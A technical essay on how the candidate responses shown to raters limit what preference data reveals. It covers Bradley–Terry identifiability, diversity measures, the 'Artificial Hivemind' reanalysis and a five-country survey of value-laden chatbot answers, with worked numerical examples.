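# Generating diverse candidate responses for preference annotation

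## Why the candidates limit what preference data can show

To create preference data, a person reads a prompt and two or more answers written by language models, then marks the answer they like best. Developers collect these choices, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and train chatbots to give answers like the ones people picked. Most research on this method is about the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers tend to organise the work by training objective and treat how the data is made as background.

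Raters can only choose from the responses they are shown. A rater who wanted a different sort of answer has no way to record that, and their choice looks like any other in the data. It is therefore worth asking who or what determined the options before asking how to learn from people's choices.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, such as a user's question to a chatbot. One or more models then write answers, called candidate responses. All the answers to one prompt make up the candidate pool, and the few that a rater sees make up the candidate set. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual maximum size of a candidate set at four. The rater picks one answer or ranks them all. Sometimes the rater is another language model, called an LLM judge.

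A ranking yields several comparisons at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. Raters ranked $K$ answers, and the developers split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A ranking of four answers, for example, gives six pairs.

From here there are two common routes to a trained model. On the older one, the developer first fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score that predicts raters' choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The other route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer that the rater picked relative to the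 one the rater passed over, and measures both against a frozen copy of the original model. The score is still there implicitly. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, it equals

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the two together.

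Both routes train on the answers in the dataset. Training can also make kinds of answers that aren't in the dataset more or less likely, but only as a side effect of its effect on the answers that are.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, identify as the basis of both routes. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ on prompt $x$ as

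$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104. Fitting a reward model is therefore what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls "logistic regression on reward differences".

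Real raters do not always follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Frauen and colleagues point out that some prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, a pattern that no single score can represent. Missing candidates are a separate problem that would remain even if every rater followed the formula exactly.

### A weight that no label can move

Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of features and $\theta$ for their weights, so that $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

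$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top [\phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b)]\big).$$

The comparison depends only on how the two answers' features differ. If both answers have the same value on a feature, that feature contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one about how healing takes time. Suppose each reply has two features, warmth (from 0 to 1) and whether it is religious (0 or 1), with true weights of 2 on warmth and $w$ on religion. If a rater compares two secular replies with warmth 0.9 and 0.4, the score gap is $2 \times 0.5 + w \times 0 = 1$, so the warmer reply should win 73% of the time, whatever $w$ is. A population that strongly prefers religious replies ($w = 3$) and one that strongly dislikes them ($w = -3$)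 would produce the same labels. A million more such pairs would pin down the weight on warmth to within about 0.01 but give no information about $w$.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Here $w$ is not identifiable. Zhu and colleagues give the general result. With $n$ labelled pairs and $d$ features, the error in the fitted weights satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

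$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta\phi_i\, \Delta\phi_i^\top,$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the feature difference in pair $i$. The right-hand side shrinks as labels accumulate, which sounds reassuring. But the left-hand side, once squared, is just the average squared error in the predicted score gaps of the pairs in the dataset. An error in the weight of a feature that never differs adds nothing to it. They also work a tiny case, two answers with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, for which $\Sigma$ has a zero in the place that belongs to the first feature. The bound then holds however wrong that weight is.

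Thin coverage can cause harm even when no kind of answer is entirely missing from the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a model that picks the highest-scoring answer falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward, for any number of labels above one. Their fix, called pessimism, is to lower the scores of the kinds of answers that the data barely cover. This guards against choosing a bad unfamiliar answer, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether people would have liked an unfamiliar answer, and if anything it entrenches the familiar ones.

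The argument also applies to real reward models, which are neural networks with no fixed list of features. If a quantity is equal for both answers in every pair of the dataset, adding it to the score changes no predicted choice, so the labels give no evidence for or against including it.

Even if annotators never compare religious and secular replies on this prompt, a reward model might generalise to grief from comparisons on prompts about marriage or illness. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, states that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. However, developers often use the same model to write the candidates for every prompt. If that model habitually gives secular replies to the bereaved, it probably gives them to the sick as well, so the connecting comparisons are scarce across all prompts.

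A trained reward model still gives a religious reply some score. If the labels don't determine that score, it most likely comes from the language model on which the developer built the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used reward models built on two families of open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A Gemma-based reward model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

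Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models under identical conditions. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the families narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In further runs, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These results show that the starting model can influence a reward model where the labels are weak, but they don't isolate the cause. The researchers did not measure how often the candidates in their datasets differed in the relevant values, and the fact that more data helped suggests that some did.

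### How often the two kinds of reply meet

Between "always" and "never" there is a wide range, and it is easy to work out what a given rate costs. Suppose that the model writes a religious reply to the grief prompt 5% of the time and a secular one otherwise, and that the developer draws each candidate independently. (The 5% is for illustration, though Zhang and colleagues, who also ran a five-country survey of what people prefer, found that current models do lean secular.) A pair contains one of each kind if the first reply is religious and the second secular, or the other way round:

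$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095.$$

So 9.5% of pairs can tell the developer something about the religious weight. For a set of four, subtract the cases in which all four replies are of one kind:

$$1 - 0.95^4 - 0.05^4 = 1 - 0.81451 - 0.00001 \approx 0.185.$$

That is 18.5%, nearly double, but more than four sets in five still offer no choice between the two.

If a model writes a religious reply 5% of the time, a batch of 10,000 pairs should contain about 9,025 with two secular replies, 25 with two religious replies and 950 with one of each. To collect 1,000 mixed pairs, the developer must pay for about 10,500 labels. If the model writes a religious reply only once in a thousand tries, mixed pairs make up 0.2% of the total, and collecting 1,000 of them takes about half a million labels. If it never writes one, buying more labels won't produce any mixed pairs.

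Disagreement between raters makes the shortage worse. Suppose that, given a mixed pair, 30% of raters always pick the religious reply and 70% always pick the secular one. A single reward model fitted to all their choices will learn a weight of $\log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ for religious replies, a mild penalty that matches neither group's preference. To serve the groups differently, the developer needs mixed pairs rated by each group, but minority raters will have seen only about 285 of the 950.

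### Not written, not shown, or not chosen

If the developer finds after labelling that no religious reply ever won, the result could have several causes, which call for different actions.

If a model has a 5% chance of producing a particular kind of response on each draw, four draws for a prompt will include no such response 81% of the time. Searching the candidate pool won't find one in those cases, so the only remedy is to generate different candidates.

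The model may also have written a religious reply that the rater never saw, because developers can generate more answers than they show. In a pool of sixteen, there is a 56% chance of at least one religious reply. But if the pool holds exactly one and the developer shows four answers at random, the rater sees it only a quarter of the time. If the developer instead shows the four answers that an existing reward model scores highest, and that model scores religious replies too low, the rater may never see it. Generating more answers won't help if the same filter removes the religious ones. One hazard of preference data that Frauen and colleagues list is that some responses are more likely than others to reach an annotator.

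Raters may also have seen the religious reply and passed it over. This is the only possibility in which the labels are evidence of how people feel about religious replies, but the reply might instead have been clumsy or too long, or the rater might have skimmed it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot separate how much raters value an answer from how closely they looked and what they pick by default. For any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A wider range of candidates doesn't resolve it either, because raters need to see an answer to judge it, but seeing it doesn't ensure that they weigh it properly.

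A developer needs enough saved data to distinguish these cases. If they kept only the winning answers, the cases look identical. If they also kept the losing answers, they can see whether the rater was offered the religious reply. If it wasn't offered, they need the whole pool and a log of what each rater saw to tell whether the reply was missing from the pool or was dropped before it reached the rater.

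### What survey researchers found about fixed lists

Pollsters have worked on a version of this problem for decades. The same public can appear to hold very different opinions depending on whether a question offers a list of answers (closed) or lets people reply in their own words (open). Zhang and colleagues cite this research and argue that preference learning researchers have largely overlooked it.

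Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a test from just after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which single issue had mattered most to their vote. Of the voters given five options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those given none. Among those given no options, 43% named an issue that was not one of the five. Voters given the list could also name another issue, but only 8% did. Most people who would have given an unlisted answer apparently chose a listed one instead. Raters comparing chatbot answers typically have even less freedom, because their task is to choose from the set.

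*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. Nearly 60% of answers to the open version of the question fell outside the five categories listed in the closed version, compared with 1% of answers to the closed version. Men were also more likely than women to value pay and advancement on the closed version, but the open version showed no such difference. This may be the more worrying finding for anyone studying how preferences vary between groups.

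These experiments show that the choice of options changes the measured opinion, sometimes by a lot, but not that the open answer is the true one. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. A person may well recognise a good answer that they would never have thought of, which is one reason to show people candidates. As a precaution, researchers sometimes run an open-ended pilot first and build the list from the most common replies, according to Pew Research Center. When Schuman and Presser rebuilt their list this way, however, it still covered only 58% of the open answers.

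### Four ways to widen the choice

Developers can draw more candidates independently by raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random), using many models, or hiring people to write. They can ask one model for several different answers in a single request, so that one religious reply in the set makes a second less likely. They can build contrast pairs, in which the two answers always differ in one chosen attribute. Or they can choose more carefully which pairs raters label, for instance by favoring pairs whose feature differences the earlier data cover poorly, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

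## What it means for a set of answers to be diverse

All four methods aim to make sets of candidate answers more diverse. But answers to the same prompt can differ in several ways, and a set that varies a lot in one way may not vary at all in another.

Variety of wording is how much the answers differ in vocabulary, sentence structure, length and layout. Variety of ideas is how many different things the answers say. Spread in quality is how far apart the best and worst answers are by standards that almost all raters share, such as accuracy and coherence. Coverage of values is whether the set includes answers that suit people with different values. Social scientists describe these differences along value dimensions, such as traditional to secular-rational, and a set covers a dimension if it has answers towards both ends.

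### Four sets of replies to one message

Take again the user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." A developer might show raters any of these sets:

- four paraphrases of the same secular advice, that grief eases with time;
- one good reply with that advice and three broken ones, of which one stops mid-sentence, one is in the wrong language and one offers tips on getting over a lost football match;
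- four good secular replies with different advice: call a friend, keep a diary, see a counsellor, take a week off work;
- four good replies with almost the same text, two of which suggest talking to a friend and two of which suggest praying.

A developer can learn little from choices among the paraphrases except which style people prefer. Choices from the set with broken replies only confirm that people dislike such replies. The four kinds of secular advice offer different ideas, so a rater can record a preference for seeing a counsellor over keeping a diary, but a rater who wants a religious reply has nothing to pick. Only the friend-or-prayer set lets raters express a preference between religious and secular replies, although it has half as many ideas as the set of secular advice and its wording hardly varies.

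### Measuring each kind of variety

The simplest measures compare the text directly. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) split each answer into overlapping strings of four characters and divide the number of strings that two answers share by the number that appear in either. "Time heals" and "time helps" have seven strings each and share four, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. Because the measure compares only wording, "time heals" and "grief fades" score 0, as they share no strings, though they express much the same thought.

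To get closer to meaning, researchers use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. They compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of $n$ answers with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is

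$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose that in the friend-or-prayer set, each pair of replies with the same advice has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and each pair with different advice has 0.85. The four replies make six pairs, two with the same advice and four with different advice, so the mean is $(2 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.85)/6 \approx 0.88$. A lower mean indicates more variety, but differences in wording, ideas or length can all lower it, and so can incoherence.

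Counting ideas requires someone, or some model, to sort the answers into kinds. If a share $p_k$ of the answers belongs to kind $k$, the effective number of kinds is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Four answers of four different kinds give $N = 4$, and an even split between two kinds gives $N = 2$. If three answers are of one kind and the fourth of another, $N = \exp(0.562) \approx 1.75$. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a similar measure, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, which gives rare kinds less weight and equals 1.6 for the same three-to-one split. Both measure variety of ideas if the answers are sorted by idea, and both depend on how finely the person sorting the answers divides them into kinds.

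Coverage is the share of prompts whose candidate set contains at least one answer of a given kind. Suppose there are five prompts with four candidates each, and the sets contain 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 religious replies. Four of the twenty candidates are religious, but coverage is 40% because they appear in only two of the five sets. Spreading the same four replies over four prompts would raise coverage to 80%. To cover a value dimension, a set needs answers from both sides, because a set with only religious or only secular replies gives annotators no choice between the two.

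For spread in quality, a developer can collect ratings and compare the best average with the worst.

The table applies these measures to the four sets. The cosines are invented for illustration, with 0.95 between paraphrases, 0.70 between replies that give different secular advice, and 0.30 for any pair that includes a broken reply.

| Candidate set | Mean cosine | Effective number of ideas | Spread in quality | Both religious and secular? |
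|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paraphrases | 0.95 | 1 | small | no |
| One good, three broken | 0.30 | 1 to 4 | large | no |
| Four kinds of secular advice | 0.70 | 4 | small | no |
| Friend or prayer | 0.88 | 2 | small | yes |

By mean cosine, the set with broken replies is the most diverse of the four, and the only set that could reveal a preference about religion is nearly as uniform as the paraphrases. The effective number for the broken set is 1 if the sorter discards the broken replies, 1.75 if it groups them into a single kind, and 4 if it counts each one as a separate kind.

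This happens in real data too. Davey and colleagues found that two small models from Google's Gemma family seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque. When they read the logs, they saw that the models had broken down and were producing incoherent strings of characters.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that language models lack diversity comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 questions from real chatbot users that allow many good answers, such as requests for ideas or creative writing. When human judges checked 100 of these questions, a majority agreed that 89 were open-ended. The researchers then had 25 models answer questions from the collection 50 times each and compared the embeddings of the answers.

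The researchers' main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and reported that they "form just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They also examined sets of answers that one model gave to the same question, and in 79% of these sets the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. The researchers called this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could narrow human creativity.

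If that is right, drawing more answers, or using more models, will mostly give raters the same ideas again. But the evidence is similarity between embeddings, and it isn't obvious how well that measures similarity between ideas.

### One big river

A September 2026 reanalysis tested this directly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They then had a language model read each answer and label what it compared time to, without using embeddings. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of 33 rarer images. (The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered a menu of several metaphors.)

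Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 models from their study, and the same labelling gave similar results. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of those answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. So the second cluster does not accurately describe the ideas, but correcting this hardly makes the models look more original, since one image dominates their answers instead of two.

The length of the tail depends on what counts as an answer. The effective number of images was 6.23 across all the images in the 750 answers. It fell to 1.86 among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, because most of the rare images came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. The lower figure seems more relevant for preference data, because a rater who picks an answer offering a river, a thief and a candle hasn't shown which of the three they like.

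Pools with different numbers of clusters can have nearly the same effective number. An even split between two images gives 2.0, and a pool with 85% rivers and five other images at 3% each gives 1.94. A developer therefore needs the share of each image as well as the effective number.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail of less common images affects the remedy. If models wrote only about rivers and weavers, they would need retraining to produce a third image, but if other images already turn up under the default prompt, a developer can look for ways to draw them out. That seems right for the pool as a whole, though the researchers did not test whether each model has a tail of its own.

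They also tried eleven other topics, such as love, food and the Internet. Answers about time were the least diverse of the twelve when they compared answers from the same model. Counting clusters was an unreliable way to measure diversity on any topic, because they found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic in the same kind of data, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

### How similar are two different ideas?

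A similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, for which Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, since they share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified such pairs in the original study's data by clustering the embeddings on 50 prompts and, separately, by having a language model label each answer's main idea on 15 prompts. The pairs found by clustering had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs found by labeling had a median of 0.70, and 20% exceeded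 0.8. A pair above the 0.8 threshold may therefore contain two distinct ideas.

The models still repeat themselves more than the prompt alone would explain, but less than the original comparison suggested. In the most comparable figure from Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because language models wrote the different-idea pairs too. If all models share a style, it would raise the similarity of even their distinct ideas.

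Answers written by people would help settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but gave up because they suspected that their crowdworkers had used language models to write most of them. Davey and colleagues instead took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a dataset written by volunteers. Most of these prompts have about three human answers each. They also sampled 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 50 times per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between two from different models, and 0.657 between two from different people.

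The fairest of these comparisons, between different models and different people, shows a gap of 0.093. People were more varied than models in every language except Basque. Model answers were about four times as long as human ones, which could distort the comparison. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and repeated the same-model comparison with other measures, the gap barely changed, but this compared the openings of long model answers with mostly complete human ones. This is decent evidence that the tested models are less varied than people. It doesn't show which ideas or values are missing, because a cosine of 0.657 among people could come from different opinions or different writing habits.

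### Min-p and better prompts

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a different sampling method, min-p, would help. Min-p discards every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is one tenth and the most likely token has a probability of 60%, min-p removes every token below 6%. It is meant to let developers raise the temperature without getting nonsense. Even with min-p, 81% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% had one above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

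Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is little evidence about other methods, and that Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change to training works better. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. An earlier critique led by Schaeffer found that min-p's inventors had left a third of the collected scores out of their human evaluation, and that the full scores showed no advantage for min-p in diversity or quality. The inventors ran a second evaluation and interpreted it as supporting min-p, but Schaeffer's team reanalysed it and again found no advantage. The dispute over min-p is hard to judge from one side's account, but the objection about other methods holds either way.

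Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt can make answers more diverse without retraining. They tried five rewordings across their 12 topics and 15 models, and the most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. They measured diversity by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings spread out. The effective rank of all the models' pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

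The effect on ideas was much smaller, though a developer who looked only at effective rank would think the choice on offer had nearly tripled. Among answers that a language model could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might be original or just obscure, and nobody rated their quality.

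Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The version of their paper dated 6 October 2026 still describes a main cluster about rivers and a secondary one about weavers. But in its limitations section, they acknowledge that this picture may be too simple and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation between creative answers. They also say they did not study quality.

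### Diverse compared with whom?

Skobelev and colleagues treat variety as something a model can have too much of. They divide the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, by that of a target population. For answers sorted into kinds, the collision probability is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of an answer of kind $k$. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the population does, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the population.

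They tested four small open models on questions from three large opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, and three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the comparison was with human solutions, some models had ratios above 1 and others below. Training on enough human answers moved the ratio towards 1 in both settings. Lack of variety is therefore common on questions about values, but it isn't inevitable in language models.

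Matching a population's variety is a sensible aim for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is less suitable for choosing candidates. One reason is that the ratio does not depend on which answers are common. If 30% of people want a religious reply and a model writes one 70% of the time, the collision probability is $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$ for both, and the ratio is a perfect 1.

Rare preferences also need more than their natural share of the candidates. As the previous section showed, mixed pairs are scarce when a model seldom writes religious replies, and their share peaks at 50% when half of the replies are religious. A developer who wants to find out what people think of religious replies should include far more of them than a representative sample of the population's own answers would contain, at least on prompts where religion is relevant.

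### The differences that people disagree about

The weighted-sum model from the previous section, in which the score gap for a pair is $\theta^\top \Delta\phi$ (weights times feature differences), makes it possible to state which differences matter. Now let the weights vary from rater to rater, with covariance matrix $V$. The variance of the score gap across raters is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta^\top \Delta\phi) = \Delta\phi^\top V\, \Delta\phi.$$

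Suppose every rater puts a weight of 2 on warmth, but 30% put a weight of 3 on religion and 70% put $-3$. The variance of the warmth weight is 0. The religion weight has a mean of $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.2$, so its variance is $9 - 1.2^2 = 7.56$. A pair that differs only in warmth has a variance of 0, however large the difference, because everyone agrees about it. A pair in which one reply is religious and the other isn't has a variance of 7.56, even if the two are otherwise identical.

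Choices between good and bad answers teach a reward model what everyone wants (a use discussed later under contrast pairs), but they don't show where people's preferences differ. Showing those differences requires candidates that vary in attributes on which people disagree, and this kind of diversity matters most for learning preferences. New wording and new ideas help only when they also make the candidates vary in these attributes.

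One sign of such an attribute is that raters disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, far more than the usual handful, and found that raters often split. The effective-number formula can also measure how split a vote is. A 24-to-1 vote gives 1.18 effective opinions, and a 13-to-12 vote gives almost exactly 2.

However, an even vote can mean either that the raters are split between two firm preferences or that they are all indifferent and picking at random. A developer can tell these apart by tracking the same raters across prompts. Those who care about religion should consistently favor the same side when the answers differ on religion, while random picks should show no pattern.

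Reward models appear to be weakest on answers that raters disagree about. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' scores tracked average human ratings less closely on these answers. Part of that drop may be statistical, since answers that split raters tend to have middling averages, which leaves less variation for any score to track.

Disagreement can only reveal attributes on which the candidates already differ. To find out what the candidates lack, researchers have to ask people what they want without relying on the model's usual answers.

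## How far default answers fall short of what people prefer

Zhang and colleagues began their work on Community Alignment, a new preference dataset, by asking about 200 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to judge answers to ten everyday prompts. Anyone who liked none of the answers could describe a better one, and participants also wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers then checked whether each written answer fitted one of four value dimensions they had picked from earlier social science or reflected some other value. Two of the four stood out, and the much larger survey that followed is mostly about them.

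### Two dimensions from the World Values Survey

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived both dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method. Researchers take ten indicators, such as happiness, trust in other people and national pride, and use factor analysis to look for two underlying scores that account for the correlations among them. They then average each score within each country to place the country on a map.

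The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the questions in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), people at the traditional end say God is very important in their lives, put obedience and faith before independence, and think abortion is never justifiable. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put security first, are wary of trusting others, and wouldn't sign a petition. People at the self-expression end care more about autonomy, tolerance and having a say in public decisions. A country can score high on one dimension and low on the other. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites the US, which is more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies but also strongly self-expressive.

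The old survey's questions about God and abortion are very different from prompts like "What are some productivity hacks?", which Zhang and colleagues used. It wasn't obvious that the dimensions would matter for answers to such prompts, so they ran a new survey.

### Four answers to each prompt

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, 15,000 in total, to match the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each participant saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from a pool of 60 that covered everyday uses such as writing help, travel tips and personal advice. For each prompt, they chose one of four short answers:

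- an answer towards one end of a value dimension;
- an answer towards the other end;
- a balanced answer;
- the default answer, which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote when asked only to keep it to two or three sentences.

Llama also wrote the first three answers, but with instructions to reflect different perspectives on a named dimension. The researchers selected and labelled the answers. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions were the subject of 42 of the 60 prompts (70%), and the rest dealt with individualism or gender roles.

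A choice scores 1 if the answer is secular-rational (or self-expressive), 0.5 if it is balanced, and 0 if it is traditional (or survival-oriented). A participant's score on a dimension is the average over their choices. Someone who picks two secular-rational answers, one balanced answer and one traditional answer gets $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$. The main analysis excludes choices of the default answer.

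Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. They clustered around the balanced midpoint, with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were not political.

### Placing 21 models on the same scale

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama that are now well behind the frontier. The models answered freely, 20 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced answer from the survey and decided which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. It made each comparison twice, once in each order, to reduce bias towards either position.

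When the models wrote in English, almost all of their average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. They also leaned this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though with more spread. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but mentioned free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

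The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of the survey answers for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. Random errors at this rate would make the models look more balanced than they are. For example, if 90% of a model's answers are truly on the secular side and the judge is right 80% of the time, the model's score will be about $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Systematic errors are more worrying because they could create a lean that isn't there. The researchers measured the judge's accuracy on short answers written to differ in values, but the models' own answers could be much longer, and the judge might label them open-minded just because they are more detailed.

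People and models are also scored differently. A person who picks the balanced answer gets 0.5, but a model gets 0.5 only when the judge's two verdicts conflict and are equally confident. Otherwise it gets 0 or 1, however small the difference. A model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced one would score close to 1, as would a strongly secular model. The scores are therefore good evidence of which way the models lean but poor evidence of how far they lean.

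### What the 41% figure counts

The paper's most quotable result is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. To compute this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that the models reached on each dimension, $s_{\min}$ for secular-rational and $e_{\min}$ for self-expression. They then counted the people who scored at least that high on both:

$$\text{share aligned} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\min} \text{ and } e_i \ge e_{\min}\}}{\text{number of people}}.$$

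Suppose the two minimums were 0.55 and 0.60. A person who scored 0.7 and 0.8 would count as aligned. A person who scored 0.5 and 0.9 would not, despite being close to the models on the first dimension and well within their range on the second. A person who scored 1 on both would count even if no model scored that high.

The 41% is the share of people whose average choices fall in a certain region. It doesn't measure how often people liked the models' answers, or show that the other 59% were unhappy with them. It also depends on which models the researchers included, since one unusual model can lower a minimum and so put more people inside the region.

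A bigger problem is that each person's score is based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, and dropping those choices leaves the average American with five or six, or fewer than three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Averages of so few choices vary a lot by chance. A person with no value preferences, choosing randomly among the three remaining answers on three prompts per dimension, would have a 63% chance (17 in 27) of scoring 0.5 or more on a given dimension and a 40% chance of doing so on both. If the models' minimums were 0.5, a population of such people would produce nearly the same headline figure.

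Scores would cluster around the midpoint, with people in every quadrant, whether or not the participants were choosing randomly, so this pattern doesn't show whether they were. A better test would be to split each person's choices in half and check whether those who favor traditional answers in one half also favor them in the other.

### The default was also the favorite

An appendix to the paper reports how often people chose the default answer. With four options, random choice would give 25%.

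| Country | Share of choices that went to the default |
|---|---|
| US | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The default response beat chance in every country and won a majority in three. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 41% figure. The default may have done well because it was a better response, since Llama didn't have to fit a set of values into three sentences when writing it.

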